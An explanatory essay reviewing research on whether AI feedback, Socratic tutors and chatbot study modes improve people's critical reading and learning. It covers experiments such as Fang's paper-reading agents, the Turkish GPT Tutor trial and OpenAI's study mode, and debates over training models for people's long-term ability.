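Popularity is a poor guide to which design works. Sabouri and colleagues' participants liked "alternative framing" best, which offered plausible but tangential context, but it wasn't among the styles that improved accuracy most. A company that chose its chatbot's style by user ratings could easily reject one that helped people judge claims. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with real users.

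Readers can also skip a question. Von Davier and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring people to type a contribution before the system would continue. They noticed that the system's later help was more relevant when people wrote something specific. But a reader in a hurry can fill the box without thinking, by typing "not sure" or, as Liu and colleagues' doubts about such designs would suggest, by pasting the question into another chatbot.

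A language model may not ask good questions unless its designers plan them carefully. In a pilot study, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate conversations between a tutor and a student who believed a fallacy from a US presidential debate. In 60 percent of the conversations, the tutor repeated the student's points without adding anything, and in 53 percent it never openly challenged the student. In 90 percent, it relied on one strategy, suggesting that the student consider the broader context and balanced perspectives. That advice fits almost any argument, so it doesn't help a student find what is wrong with a particular argument.

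Their own tutor first identifies the weak part of the student's argument. If a student says that a candidate is unfit because a friend was involved in a scandal, the tutor can ask for evidence that the friend's conduct affected the candidate's work. If the student gives evidence but doesn't link it to the conclusion, the tutor asks about the underlying assumption. If the argument is complete but flawed, it offers a rebuttal. Twenty people who tried the tutor rated it above ordinary language models, but their ratings measure only how well it seemed to teach. Finding out whether they learned anything would require testing them on a new fallacy without the tutor.

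## Feedback on the reader's own written answers

Shi and colleagues' tutor responds to what a student has argued, which a question written in advance can't do. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading*, built this kind of response into software for reading research papers and tested what students learned from it. Students answered a question about a paper, AI agents (language models told to respond as researchers from particular fields) commented on the answer, and the students revised it. After two weeks, students who worked with agents wrote clearly better answers about a new paper. Students who saw only a fixed reminder to revise improved much less.

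### One question from start to finish

A student works through a section of a paper like this:

1. She clicks a button beside the section's title, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a question about that section.
2. She reads the section and types an answer.
3. One or more agents judge her answer and then give an improved one, each in under 100 words. She can check the references behind what they tell her.
4. She revises her answer.
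5. The software comments on how well the revision deals with the agents' points.
6. She can then click another button to highlight the section's key sentences and see whether she missed anything.

Students in an early trial wanted help finding the important parts, but Fang and colleagues worried that pointing them out too soon would make readers less active, so the highlights come last. However, if a student highlights a sentence that overlaps with a key one, the software shows her the key sentence straight away.

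The software's questions are less critical than one might expect. For a paper on using AI in family art therapy, one of them was how the paper's ideas could inform technology outside therapy. For the same section, an older set of questions written by people included "Are these implications really insightful?" Twelve senior PhD researchers rated the software's questions as more critical on average, though harder to understand. But answering the older question means judging the paper's claims, which is closer to critical thinking in the sense used here than extending those claims, as the software's question requires.

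### Agents compared with a fixed reminder

The experiment had 46 undergraduate and master's students, who either had no training in critical reading or rated themselves average or worse at it. Each took a 90-minute test on a short paper about AI or chatbots. Over the next two weeks they read six more papers and answered at least 18 questions, then took another 90-minute test on a new paper. Half the students got the two test papers in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the papers can't explain the results.

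Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 15 students to one agent, 15 to three agents from different fields, and 16 to the reminder. The reminder was a prompt to check whether the answer reflected what the paper stated and whether it had missed any important information or other perspectives, with a suggestion to reread the section. All three groups got AI-written questions, so the experiment tests the effect of the feedback, not of the questions.

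Four PhD students graded the test answers from 1 to 4 on five aspects of critical thinking, including use of evidence. They read the answers in random order, so they couldn't tell which test an answer came from.

| Average grade (1 to 4) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2.48 | 3.15 | +0.67 |
| Three agents | 2.74 | 3.17 | +0.43 |
| Fixed reminder | 2.56 | 2.72 | +0.16 |

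Students improved more with the AI feedback than with the fixed reminder. Both agent groups improved significantly and the reminder group did not. That alone wouldn't prove that the groups differed, but a test of whether improvement depended on the group was also significant. Fang and colleagues report effect sizes of 1.18 for one agent and 1.28 for three, but these measure each group's change from its own earlier scores. Subtracting the reminder group's gain and dividing by the standard deviation of the first test's scores gives effect sizes of about 0.8 for one agent and 0.4 for three. With about 15 students in each group, both figures are very uncertain.

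Scores for use of evidence, the aspect that matters most for judging claims, rose by 0.78 points with one agent, 0.50 with three and 0.17 with the reminder. The groups' gains on context and assumptions did not differ significantly.

The graders' scores don't show an advantage for three agents over one, although students with three agents more often said that their skill at analysis had improved (8 of 15, compared with 2 of 15). Four students with three agents also complained of nitpicking, and one said that every comment took the form "Yes, but", even when the answer had already covered the point. No one with a single agent made this complaint, although the agents had nearly the same instructions, so the students were probably reacting to the number of objections.

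### Whether the students took the final test alone

The students almost certainly took the final test without the agents, though Fang and colleagues never say so explicitly. They write that the final test followed "the same flow" as the earlier one, in which students read each question, read the section and wrote an answer. Nobody had agents during the earlier test, because the researchers had not yet assigned the groups. However, in their limitations section they suggest that future research should look at how students read "without interface support", which could imply that this study did not. They may mean reading over a longer period, since they tested students within three days of the training.

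If that reading is right, this is some of the best evidence that AI feedback can improve unassisted critical thinking. The students worked at home and could have opened another chatbot, but they had to record their screens.

The final test still gave students the questions, so nobody tested whether they had become better at noticing for themselves that something needs questioning, as readers of an ordinary article must. The test questions were also the same kind as the practice questions. After reading at least 18 model answers, students may have learned what a good answer to them looks like, for example that it brings in ideas from another field. One student said she now thinks about how a paper would look to a social scientist or a computer scientist. She may have improved her judgement, picked up a habit that graders reward, or both.

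Motivation could also explain part of the gap. Seven of the 16 students who got the reminder called it the least helpful or satisfying feature, and after two weeks of reading the same short reminder, students may not have tried very hard on the last test. Four others liked the reminder because it made them rethink their answers.

### Self-ratings and workload

Students with agents also rated their own critical thinking higher, at about 5.1 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 for the reminder group. These ratings add little to the graders' scores because nearly all the questions were about the software, such as whether "the system helps me reflect on my thinking", and the reminder group's software offered much less help. Students also answered them only after the training, so the ratings can't show a change.

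The three groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly on any measure, and average mental demand was between 7.8 and 7.9 in each group. In the English schools, pupils found using the chatbot easier than taking notes, and they remembered less. In this study, students with agents found the work about as demanding as students without them did, which would be expected if the students were still doing most of the thinking. However, a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

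### Why the reader should answer first

As with the article about closing a city centre to cars, a reader who writes her answer before getting feedback has already worked through the judgement, so the feedback can address a gap in her answer.

Fang and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this order, however, because all three groups wrote an answer before they got any feedback. It shows that comments can add something to a first attempt. To find out whether writing first mattered, the researchers would have needed a group that read the agents' answers before writing.

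*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) varied when people could use a chatbot. The 393 participants imagined they were city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water it had polluted. They read seven documents, some less trustworthy than others, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. Some had the chatbot for the first third of the time, some for the last third, some throughout, and some not at all. The essay score mainly counts valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how far to trust them.

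| Average essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for the first third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Chatbot throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Chatbot for the last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| No chatbot | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 30 minutes, people who started alone wrote better essays. With 10 minutes, people who had to wait for the chatbot did worst, and many couldn't use it effectively in the time left. No difference between two groups in the 30-minute column is significant by itself, but the reversal between the two columns is clear. Answering first therefore seems to suit readers who have time to finish an answer, and many people checking a claim on their phones don't have that time.

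People who got the chatbot late didn't score higher on the essay than people who had no chatbot, but their essays were more balanced. With 30 minutes, both groups made about five valid arguments, but the gap between the number of arguments on each side was 3.4 with the late chatbot and 4.4 without one. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added about two arguments for it, but these had also appeared in the chatbot's replies and probably came from there. Kelly and Burkell would object that thinking of the other side was part of the exercise. A balanced essay also isn't always better, because the evidence sometimes favours one side.

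*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and two universities, tested an "Engage-to-Unlock" chatbot with people writing essays on the four-day working week. The chatbot only guided writers until their essays contained a position and a reason for it, and then offered direct answers and text. On average, text copied word for word from the AI made up 27 percent of the final essays, compared with 47 percent when people had an ordinary chatbot from the start.

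But another group did about as well on this measure, at 25 percent. These people got the same guidance and then the full chatbot after a similar delay, whether or not they had written anything. Perhaps the delay and the guidance matter more than the commitment. The comparison is rough, because Su and colleagues recruited this group later and about a third of its members finished before getting the full chatbot.

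Everyone then judged eight passages without AI, four of which contained errors. The Engage-to-Unlock group finished faster than the delayed group and was better at naming the kind of error once they had found one, but the two groups spotted about the same number of errors. Across the whole study, people caught only 49 percent of the flawed passages, which is a bigger problem than how fast they worked.

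### When the revision is the AI's work

Having readers answer before they see the AI's feedback keeps it from shaping their first answer, but not their revision. Suppose the reader of the car-free city article gets this comment: "You rely on one city. A stronger answer would compare its sales with those of similar cities that stayed open to cars." She might think about which cities would make a fair comparison and rewrite her answer, or she might paste the comment's second sentence into it. Either way the answer improves, and a teacher who sees only the revision may not be able to tell which she did.

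Fang and colleagues' design leaves open whether students did their own thinking or copied the agents. Each agent was instructed to judge the answer and then provide an improved one, so students always had something to copy before they revised. The researchers also found more distinct viewpoints in the agent groups' practice answers, but their count doesn't distinguish students' own ideas from those taken from an agent. The final test is more reassuring because students had nothing to copy. Their answers on a new paper probably wouldn't have improved so much if they had only been pasting during practice.

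Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, ran a trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course. Teaching assistants commented on the students' essays, either alone or with AI suggestions they could use, edit or ignore. Students whose assistants had AI suggestions wrote better revised essays, by 0.50 standard deviations, but the two groups did not differ significantly on a later test of what they had learned. However, the comparison group received comments from trained people, which is a harder standard to beat than a fixed reminder.

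People also accept bad advice about their own work. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had 129 students in a US data science course draft a research proposal and then decide which of eight AI suggestions to accept. Four were deliberately flawed. One was to use a made-up or misapplied theory, with invented references. The students accepted 65 percent of the flawed suggestions, even though they had written their own drafts (nearly half with some help from AI) and saw a warning that AI can make mistakes.

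When they had to write a reason for each decision, they accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions and no fewer of the sound ones, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. But many of the reasons were weak. One student accepted the dubious theory because "extra evidence always nice", and some gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Those rejections were correct, but the reason didn't show whether they had seen the flaw. Perhaps having to write any reason slows people down enough to help, even when the reason is poor.

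Students can also ignore feedback. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), a study of a much larger set of student work, students made edits in 28.9 percent of cases when the feedback was built into the steps of the task, but in only 0.2 percent when they had to ask for the AI's help. Readers may rarely get criticism from software that gives it only on request.

### Three months of comments on school essays

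In *Using AI-Generated Feedback to Improve Critical Thinking and Writing Proficiency* (2026), Zhu, Zhai and colleagues tested AI feedback on first drafts with 260 sixth-graders, aged 11 to 13, at a Chinese primary school. Each pupil wrote seven essays by hand over three months. A tool called WISE Agent, built on the DeepSeek language model, read a scan of each essay and commented on its logic and on whether it considered other perspectives. The feedback took about 40 seconds on average. Pupils revised the essay themselves, and then a teacher reviewed it.

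The study had no comparison group, so any change might have come from three months of lessons, from writing seven essays, or from getting older. The researchers write that the school's curriculum ruled out a randomised comparison group.

The total score for critical thinking hardly changed, with an effect size of 0.05 (p = 0.394). Of its seven dimensions, truth-seeking and confidence in one's own critical thinking rose, cognitive maturity fell, and the other four showed no significant change. The two increases remain significant after a correction for running seven tests, but the decline does not.

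Zhu and colleagues suggest that maturity scores fell because the AI's comments had shown pupils that the issues were more complicated than they had thought. This is possible, but they didn't test it, and with this explanation they could count either a rise or a fall as progress. The scores also come from a questionnaire about pupils' attitudes. A pupil can become keener to seek the truth, or more confident that she thinks critically, without getting better at judging an argument.

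The researchers also report that critical thinking scores rose by 18 percent among the strongest pupils, 12 percent in the middle group and 8 percent among the weakest. These figures can't come from the same questionnaire, because its total score would then have clearly risen. They may refer to grades for the essays pupils wrote as part of the programme. The study shows that a school can give every pupil quick comments on several essays, but it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the tool is "an effective cognitive scaffold".

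### Critical Inker and CoNewsReader

*Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a writing tool that makes it harder to copy a correction. It gives no feedback while the writer types. When the writer asks for an analysis, the tool identifies the claims in the text and the reasons given for them, then checks whether each reason supports its claim. One version marks the faulty steps in red and explains them. The other asks the writer how a particular reason supports a particular claim, and is instructed not to reveal the problem. It adds a note to the text only after the writer has put the problem into words, and the note records what the writer wants to change.

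The main tests measured the software's accuracy. In 100 essays, the links it found between claims and reasons overlapped 91 percent with those human readers had marked. It correctly judged whether one sentence followed from another in 87 of 100 pairs. Arguments in real essays are probably harder to judge, and even at that accuracy the tool would sometimes ask a writer to defend a sound step or let a bad one pass. Seven people tried the tool, three with the red marks and four with the questions. One comment from those four was that it "let me think for myself", and another was that it had asked about something the next sentences answered. Nobody tested whether any of the seven argued better afterwards.

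Reading software could work in a similar way. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) describes a feature in which the reader writes her own note beside a passage and the AI then suggests how to improve it. Another feature marks her answers to practice questions right or wrong. Right-or-wrong marking works for questions about what the text states, but less well for judgements on which careful readers could disagree.

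CoNewsReader supports readers of social media news differently, without commenting on what they write. It uses other people's comments on a post to summarise the story, sorts those comments into types such as analysis and scepticism, and turns the sceptical ones into questions. In *CoNewsReader*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 24 students read two posts with the tool and two with an ordinary layout. The students had eight minutes to read each post and four to write what they understood and thought of it, without looking back.

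Two researchers scored the writing from 1 to 5 without knowing which layout each student had used. The average score for logic was 3.6 with CoNewsReader and 3.0 without it, and the average for how well students supported their views was 3.3 compared with 2.9. But the students never judged a new post without the software, and they had just read a summary, objections and questions, so they may have been repeating points it had picked out for them.

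The students also reported less effort with CoNewsReader (4.2 instead of 5.2 on a seven-point scale) and more confidence in what they had written. Saving some of that effort probably did no harm, since scrolling past jokes and advertisements doesn't improve anyone's reading. The added confidence is harder to interpret. One student felt she was "thinking from the right perspective" because she had seen more people who agreed with her, but their agreement is a good reason for confidence only if they had judged the story well.

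## Tutors that hold back the answer

Some AI tutors let people ask for help at any point but won't give them the answer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) made this design prominent with an experiment on nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils. Some pupils practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The version that gave hints removed most of this harm, but pupils who used it did no better than those who had practised without AI.

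### Two tutors and an exam

The experiment took place at a large high school in autumn 2023. It covered about 50 ninth- to eleventh-grade classrooms and ran over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

Suppose a pupil is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20 and types "what is x?" The ordinary chatbot, GPT Base, would probably reply that x is 5 and show the working. The restricted chatbot, GPT Tutor, had hints from teachers and instructions not to reveal solutions, so it might ask what she could do to both sides to get rid of the 5.

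| Grades compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (ordinary chatbot) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (hints only) | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. If pupils without AI had averaged 30 out of 100 (an invented figure) on both the practice and the exam, GPT Base users would have averaged about 44 on the practice and 25 on the exam. GPT Tutor users would have averaged about 68 on the practice and 30 on the exam.

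In their meta-analysis, Contractor and Reyes give this 17 percent loss as 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect. Both figures can be right if the pupils' scores were very spread out, with a standard deviation about nine-tenths of the average score.

Bastani and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT Tutor's safeguards "largely mitigated" the harm. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports more plainly that pupils who had practised alone did as well on the exam as the tutored pupils. GPT Tutor may still have made some difference, but a benefit close to the gain in practice would probably have shown up in a study this large.

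The large gain in practice may have disappeared because a hint often tells a pupil which step to take, and on the exam she has to find that step herself. A pupil who can subtract 5 from both sides when prompted may not think of doing it alone, just as people in the tumour experiment needed a reminder.

Bastani and colleagues found that pupils tried to use GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, adds that pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. Pupils who think they have learned the material have little reason to practise without the chatbot.

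Unlike the other chatbot, GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the teachers' hints. It may have protected pupils by withholding answers, by giving good hints, or both. Testing a third chatbot that had the same hints but could also give answers would have helped separate these explanations. The distinction matters outside the classroom, because no teacher has written hints for the article someone is reading.

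### Study modes in ordinary chatbots

AI companies have since added similar tutors to their general chatbots. Anthropic introduced a Learning mode for Claude in April 2025, OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July, and Google followed with Guided Learning in Gemini.

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a mode that uses Socratic questions, hints and prompts for self-reflection "instead of providing answers outright". The mode also quizzes students and adjusts its explanations to their level. OpenAI designed it for college students and built it from system instructions, which the company gives the model before each conversation. OpenAI could change these quickly in response to student feedback, but warned that they would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes".

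A student who asks ChatGPT's study mode for the answer may get it. *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, advises users who were given a direct answer to ask for hints or for one question at a time. This makes the student, who may want the answer, partly responsible for getting the tutor to hold it back.

Leaving study mode is easy. On a computer, the user places the cursor next to "Study" in the message box and presses Backspace. OpenAI says this flexibility lets people change their goals during a conversation. But a student who meant to work through a problem can also leave because it has become hard, which is when the practice might help her most.

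Universities and schools with certain ChatGPT accounts can require study mode, in which case the button to select it disappears. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can schedule "Study hours", during which eligible new conversations start in study mode. But the schedule doesn't apply to GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, or to existing conversations, so a teenager could avoid study mode by continuing an existing chat.

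In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT moves users there automatically if they give an age in that range or its software estimates that they are under 18. When a teenager appears to be taking a shortcut on homework, a reminder can redirect them to study mode. Adults placed in the teen version by mistake can verify their age to leave it, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

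The change impressed 杨三喜 (2026), a commentator for the newspaper China Education Daily, who urged AI companies in China to learn from it. The commentary describes a system that won't give teenagers the answer and offers only hints and corrections at key points. OpenAI makes the weaker claim that the chatbot "can guide them toward the steps and questions" they need, which is not a promise to withhold the answer.

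### What the trials compared

OpenAI ran its own randomised trial of study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics, and reported early results in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). A control group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups used different versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes, and swapped versions between subjects.

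In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15 percent higher than the control group. In neuroscience they scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. OpenAI notes that technical problems reduced the time some students spent with study mode in neuroscience. That may explain the weaker result. But since only one of the two subjects showed a clear gain, chance may also have inflated the microeconomics figure.

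The comparison includes everyone who was offered study mode, even those who hardly used it, so it probably understates the effect on those who used it throughout.

A larger problem is that no group had ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether students gained because study mode held back answers and offered questions and hints, or because they had ChatGPT at all. At Middlebury, students with ordinary ChatGPT scored about 12 percent higher in relative terms on the first test than students with Google, close to the trial's 15 percent gain over web search. The two experiments used different students, subjects and tests, so this doesn't show that the two kinds of chatbot work equally well.

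A 2025 trial in UK classrooms tested Google's LearnLM, an AI model adapted for teaching. According to Contractor and Reyes, the trial compared LearnLM with pre-written hints and with human tutors on a maths platform for secondary schools. This comparison is useful to a school deciding whether AI could stand in for tutors it can't afford. But the trial didn't compare a tutor that holds back answers with a chatbot that gives them, so it doesn't answer the question here.

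| AI tutor | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|
| GPT Tutor (Bastani and colleagues) | An ordinary chatbot; practice without AI |
| Study mode (OpenAI) | Web search and videos without AI |
| LearnLM (Google) | Pre-written hints; human tutors |

Of these three, only the Turkish experiment can show how a restricted tutor compares with both an ordinary chatbot and no AI. It found clear evidence that the restricted tutor was better than the chatbot, but no evidence that it was better than no AI.

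A study of university students learning mathematical proofs also found that an AI tutor helped with practice but not with exams. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), some students got a tutor called GPTutor earlier than others. Before the others got it, the early group scored 2.7 points higher on homework (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 5.1). The difference disappeared once everyone had the tutor. The early group scored 2.3 points lower on the next midterm and 2.5 points higher on the one after that, but neither difference was statistically significant.

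All of these trials tested maths, economics or neuroscience. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), Microsoft's review of the evidence, warns that general-purpose tools without guardrails can harm critical thinking. That may be true, but maths exam results are weak evidence for it, and it isn't obvious what a tool with guardrails should hold back from a reader.

An algebra tutor should hold back the solution. A tutor helping someone read the article about closing a city centre to cars could hold back the verdict that the argument is weak, but if it asked about sales in cities that stayed open to cars, it would still do most of the reader's thinking for her. It could instead ask what else she would want to know. If she asks for sales in other cities, the tutor should probably tell her, because she can't work out the figures by thinking harder. A good reading tutor would probably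 give facts freely and hold back the judgement, which is a harder rule for a chatbot to follow than "don't give the value of x".

### Choosing the easier tool

A tutor that holds back the answer can help only people who keep using it. Yan Lixiang, an education researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, ran into this problem on a university course, according to 张, who relays a 2026 report in Nature. Some of Yan's students were reluctant to use AI tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning and compare answers. The tools took more time, and the students preferred ChatGPT, which answered directly. 张 doesn't say how many students felt this way or whether they learned less.

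Their choice is easy to understand, because a tool that asks for a student's reasoning slows her down without any benefit if her aim is to hand in the work. Yan had also found that an AI agent could complete every assignment on the online course, answer its questions and join its discussions.

Other students say they want the slower tool, which holds back the answer. In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) analysed essays on whether using AI changes what it means to learn. The essays were by 49 students at three German-speaking schools in Switzerland, with a median age of 17. In 39 of the essays, students linked reliance on AI to thinking less, and in 26 they described at least one way AI could support their thinking rather than replace it. One student wrote that when a tutor doesn't hand over the answer, "you think even more critically".

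This is better evidence of what students think when a teacher asks them to write about learning than of what they want and need, though Favero and colleagues take it as the latter. The students wrote these drafts without AI, in a setting where praising effort was safe. One of them wrote of people under stress that "it's easy for them to slip into casually using AI". Yan's students and the Swiss students may not disagree much, since people can sincerely want to learn and still take the quick answer when an assignment is due.

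It is hard to establish how often students take it. Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers, according to FutureEd, an education policy centre. In the Middlebury experiment, by contrast, most students who used ChatGPT got at least some explanations from it. In the October 2026 version of Contractor and Reyes' paper, whose figures differ from those given earlier, 61 percent of the AI users only worked with it as a tutor. Another 27 percent did this and also had it do some of the work, and 9 percent only had it do the work. Nobody made them use a study mode, but the test and its prizes gave them a reason to learn.

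This suggests changing what students gain from the quick answer, as well as changing the chatbot. 杨三喜 recommends that pupils write more of their essays in class, where it is harder to have AI write for them. 张 reports that some American university teachers have begun to count in-class writing, spoken answers and records of how students worked toward grades. A student who must defend her essay aloud has a reason to understand it, whichever chatbot she uses.

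Homework gives pupils less reason to hold back. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) covers a study of 26,000 Chinese students, probably the one by Strömberg and colleagues mentioned earlier. The one-fifth figure comes from comparing students who used AI homework tools with those who didn't. Pupils who were already struggling may have been more likely to use the tools, so the figure could overstate the harm.

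Researchers could adapt a chess study to test how much it matters that readers can choose to ask for an answer. Contractor and Reyes describe a 12-week chess training programme in which Poulidis and colleagues compared two versions of an AI coach. One gave tips at key moments, and the other also let students ask for help whenever they liked. With articles, one group would get a question after each section, and the other would get the same questions but could also ask for a verdict at any time. If the second group were worse at judging new articles on their own a month later, the option of a quick answer would be harmful even with a good tutor available.

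### Training models for people's long-term ability

Liu and colleagues, whose participants did worse after losing access to GPT-5, think study modes don't address the main problem. They write that Socratic chatbots and limits on use might help "at the margins" but are only "band-aids", because people would still be tempted to hand their work to the AI. They would rather change what developers train models to do.

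Liu and colleagues compare a chatbot with a mentor. When a student keeps asking for help with coding problems, a good mentor eventually stops solving them and talks to the student about practising, because the mentor cares whether the student will be able to code next year. By contrast, they call today's AI systems "short-sighted collaborators" that give complete answers at once and rarely refuse.

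Models tend to give the answer partly because of how they are trained. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. Someone trying to finish a worksheet would usually rather get the solution than a question about it. If enough raters share that preference, the model learns to give solutions, even if no one at the company intended to harm students' learning.

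Liu and colleagues want developers to aim for more than short-term satisfaction, but they don't set out a training method. A company could randomly vary how its chatbot helps people judge an article, test them a week later on a new article without AI, and train the model to give the kinds of help that led to better scores. This would be slow and expensive. Few users would agree to take the test, and those who did would probably be keener to learn than the rest.

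OpenAI is building a Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which includes software that finds moments of learning in real conversations and grades them, partly on whether they follow good teaching principles. OpenAI intends to use the results to improve its models, and it wrote in 2025 that it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. Grading conversations is quick, but a chatbot can ask excellent questions without teaching anything. Training a model on such grades might make it sound more like a good teacher without improving what people can do alone.

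The suite also follows the same students over time and includes outside tests of critical thinking and memory. OpenAI and its partners are studying it with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that gets mixed exam results and then announces a new way to measure learning. That suspicion is healthy but a bit hard on the outside tests, which are the most valuable part of the suite. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted in March that OpenAI had published no long-term results.

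Even if a model were well trained to hold back, people could switch to a chatbot that didn't, much as some of Yan's students went to ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues raise this difficulty about Socratic chatbots. Training would solve the problem only if most companies trained their models this way, or if the model held back so selectively that people had little reason to leave. A human mentor can be selective because they know what the student is trying to learn, but a question to a chatbot about a contract may not show whether the user is a law student or a tenant who has to sign tomorrow.

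Liu and colleagues are also less certain about Socratic chatbots than "band-aids" suggests. In their limitations section, they call it an open question whether such a chatbot could help people without making them give up sooner, and they say that their results for people who asked for hints tentatively support looking into it. Their experiments used an assistant that gave full answers on demand, so they argue for their doubts about Socratic chatbots but haven't tested them. The argument is plausible and fits what happened on Yan's course, but the Turkish experiment shows that restricting a tool can make a large difference while people are using it.

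### Adults who don't want a lesson

A good objection to making chatbots hold back answers by default is that adults can decide for themselves what they want to learn. A man who asks whether his medicine is safe with grapefruit juice wants a prompt answer. A historian may be happy to let a chatbot check her statistics for the rest of her life and spend the time in archives. A chatbot that answered either of them with a guiding question would be treating them as pupils, though neither asked to be taught. On this view, an optional study mode is about right, because people who want it can turn it on and everyone else can still get direct answers.

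The Middlebury result supports the reply, since adults with free access to ordinary ChatGPT learned more on average than those without it. They also guessed fairly accurately how much it had changed their scores. If people know what they are giving up, it is hard to object to their choice.

The reply is weaker when people don't know what they are missing. The pupils in Turkey overestimated what they had learned, and a reader who accepts a chatbot's verdict on an article may never find out that she could have reached a better one herself. The reply is also weaker for children, because they can't be expected to know which skills they will need, and their parents and teachers already make many such choices for them. 杨三喜 notes that the Beijing education authorities advise against primary pupils using AI tools on their own.

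Adults might still want some protection from their own impatience. According to OpenAI's announcement of the teen version, both teenagers and their parents can choose hours when study mode is on by default. An adult who wants to get better at judging the news could use the same feature, deciding on Sunday that the chatbot will ask for her view first all week. She would be setting the rule herself, before she was tired and halfway through a difficult article. She could still switch it off, but she would no longer have to remember to switch it on, as she does now.
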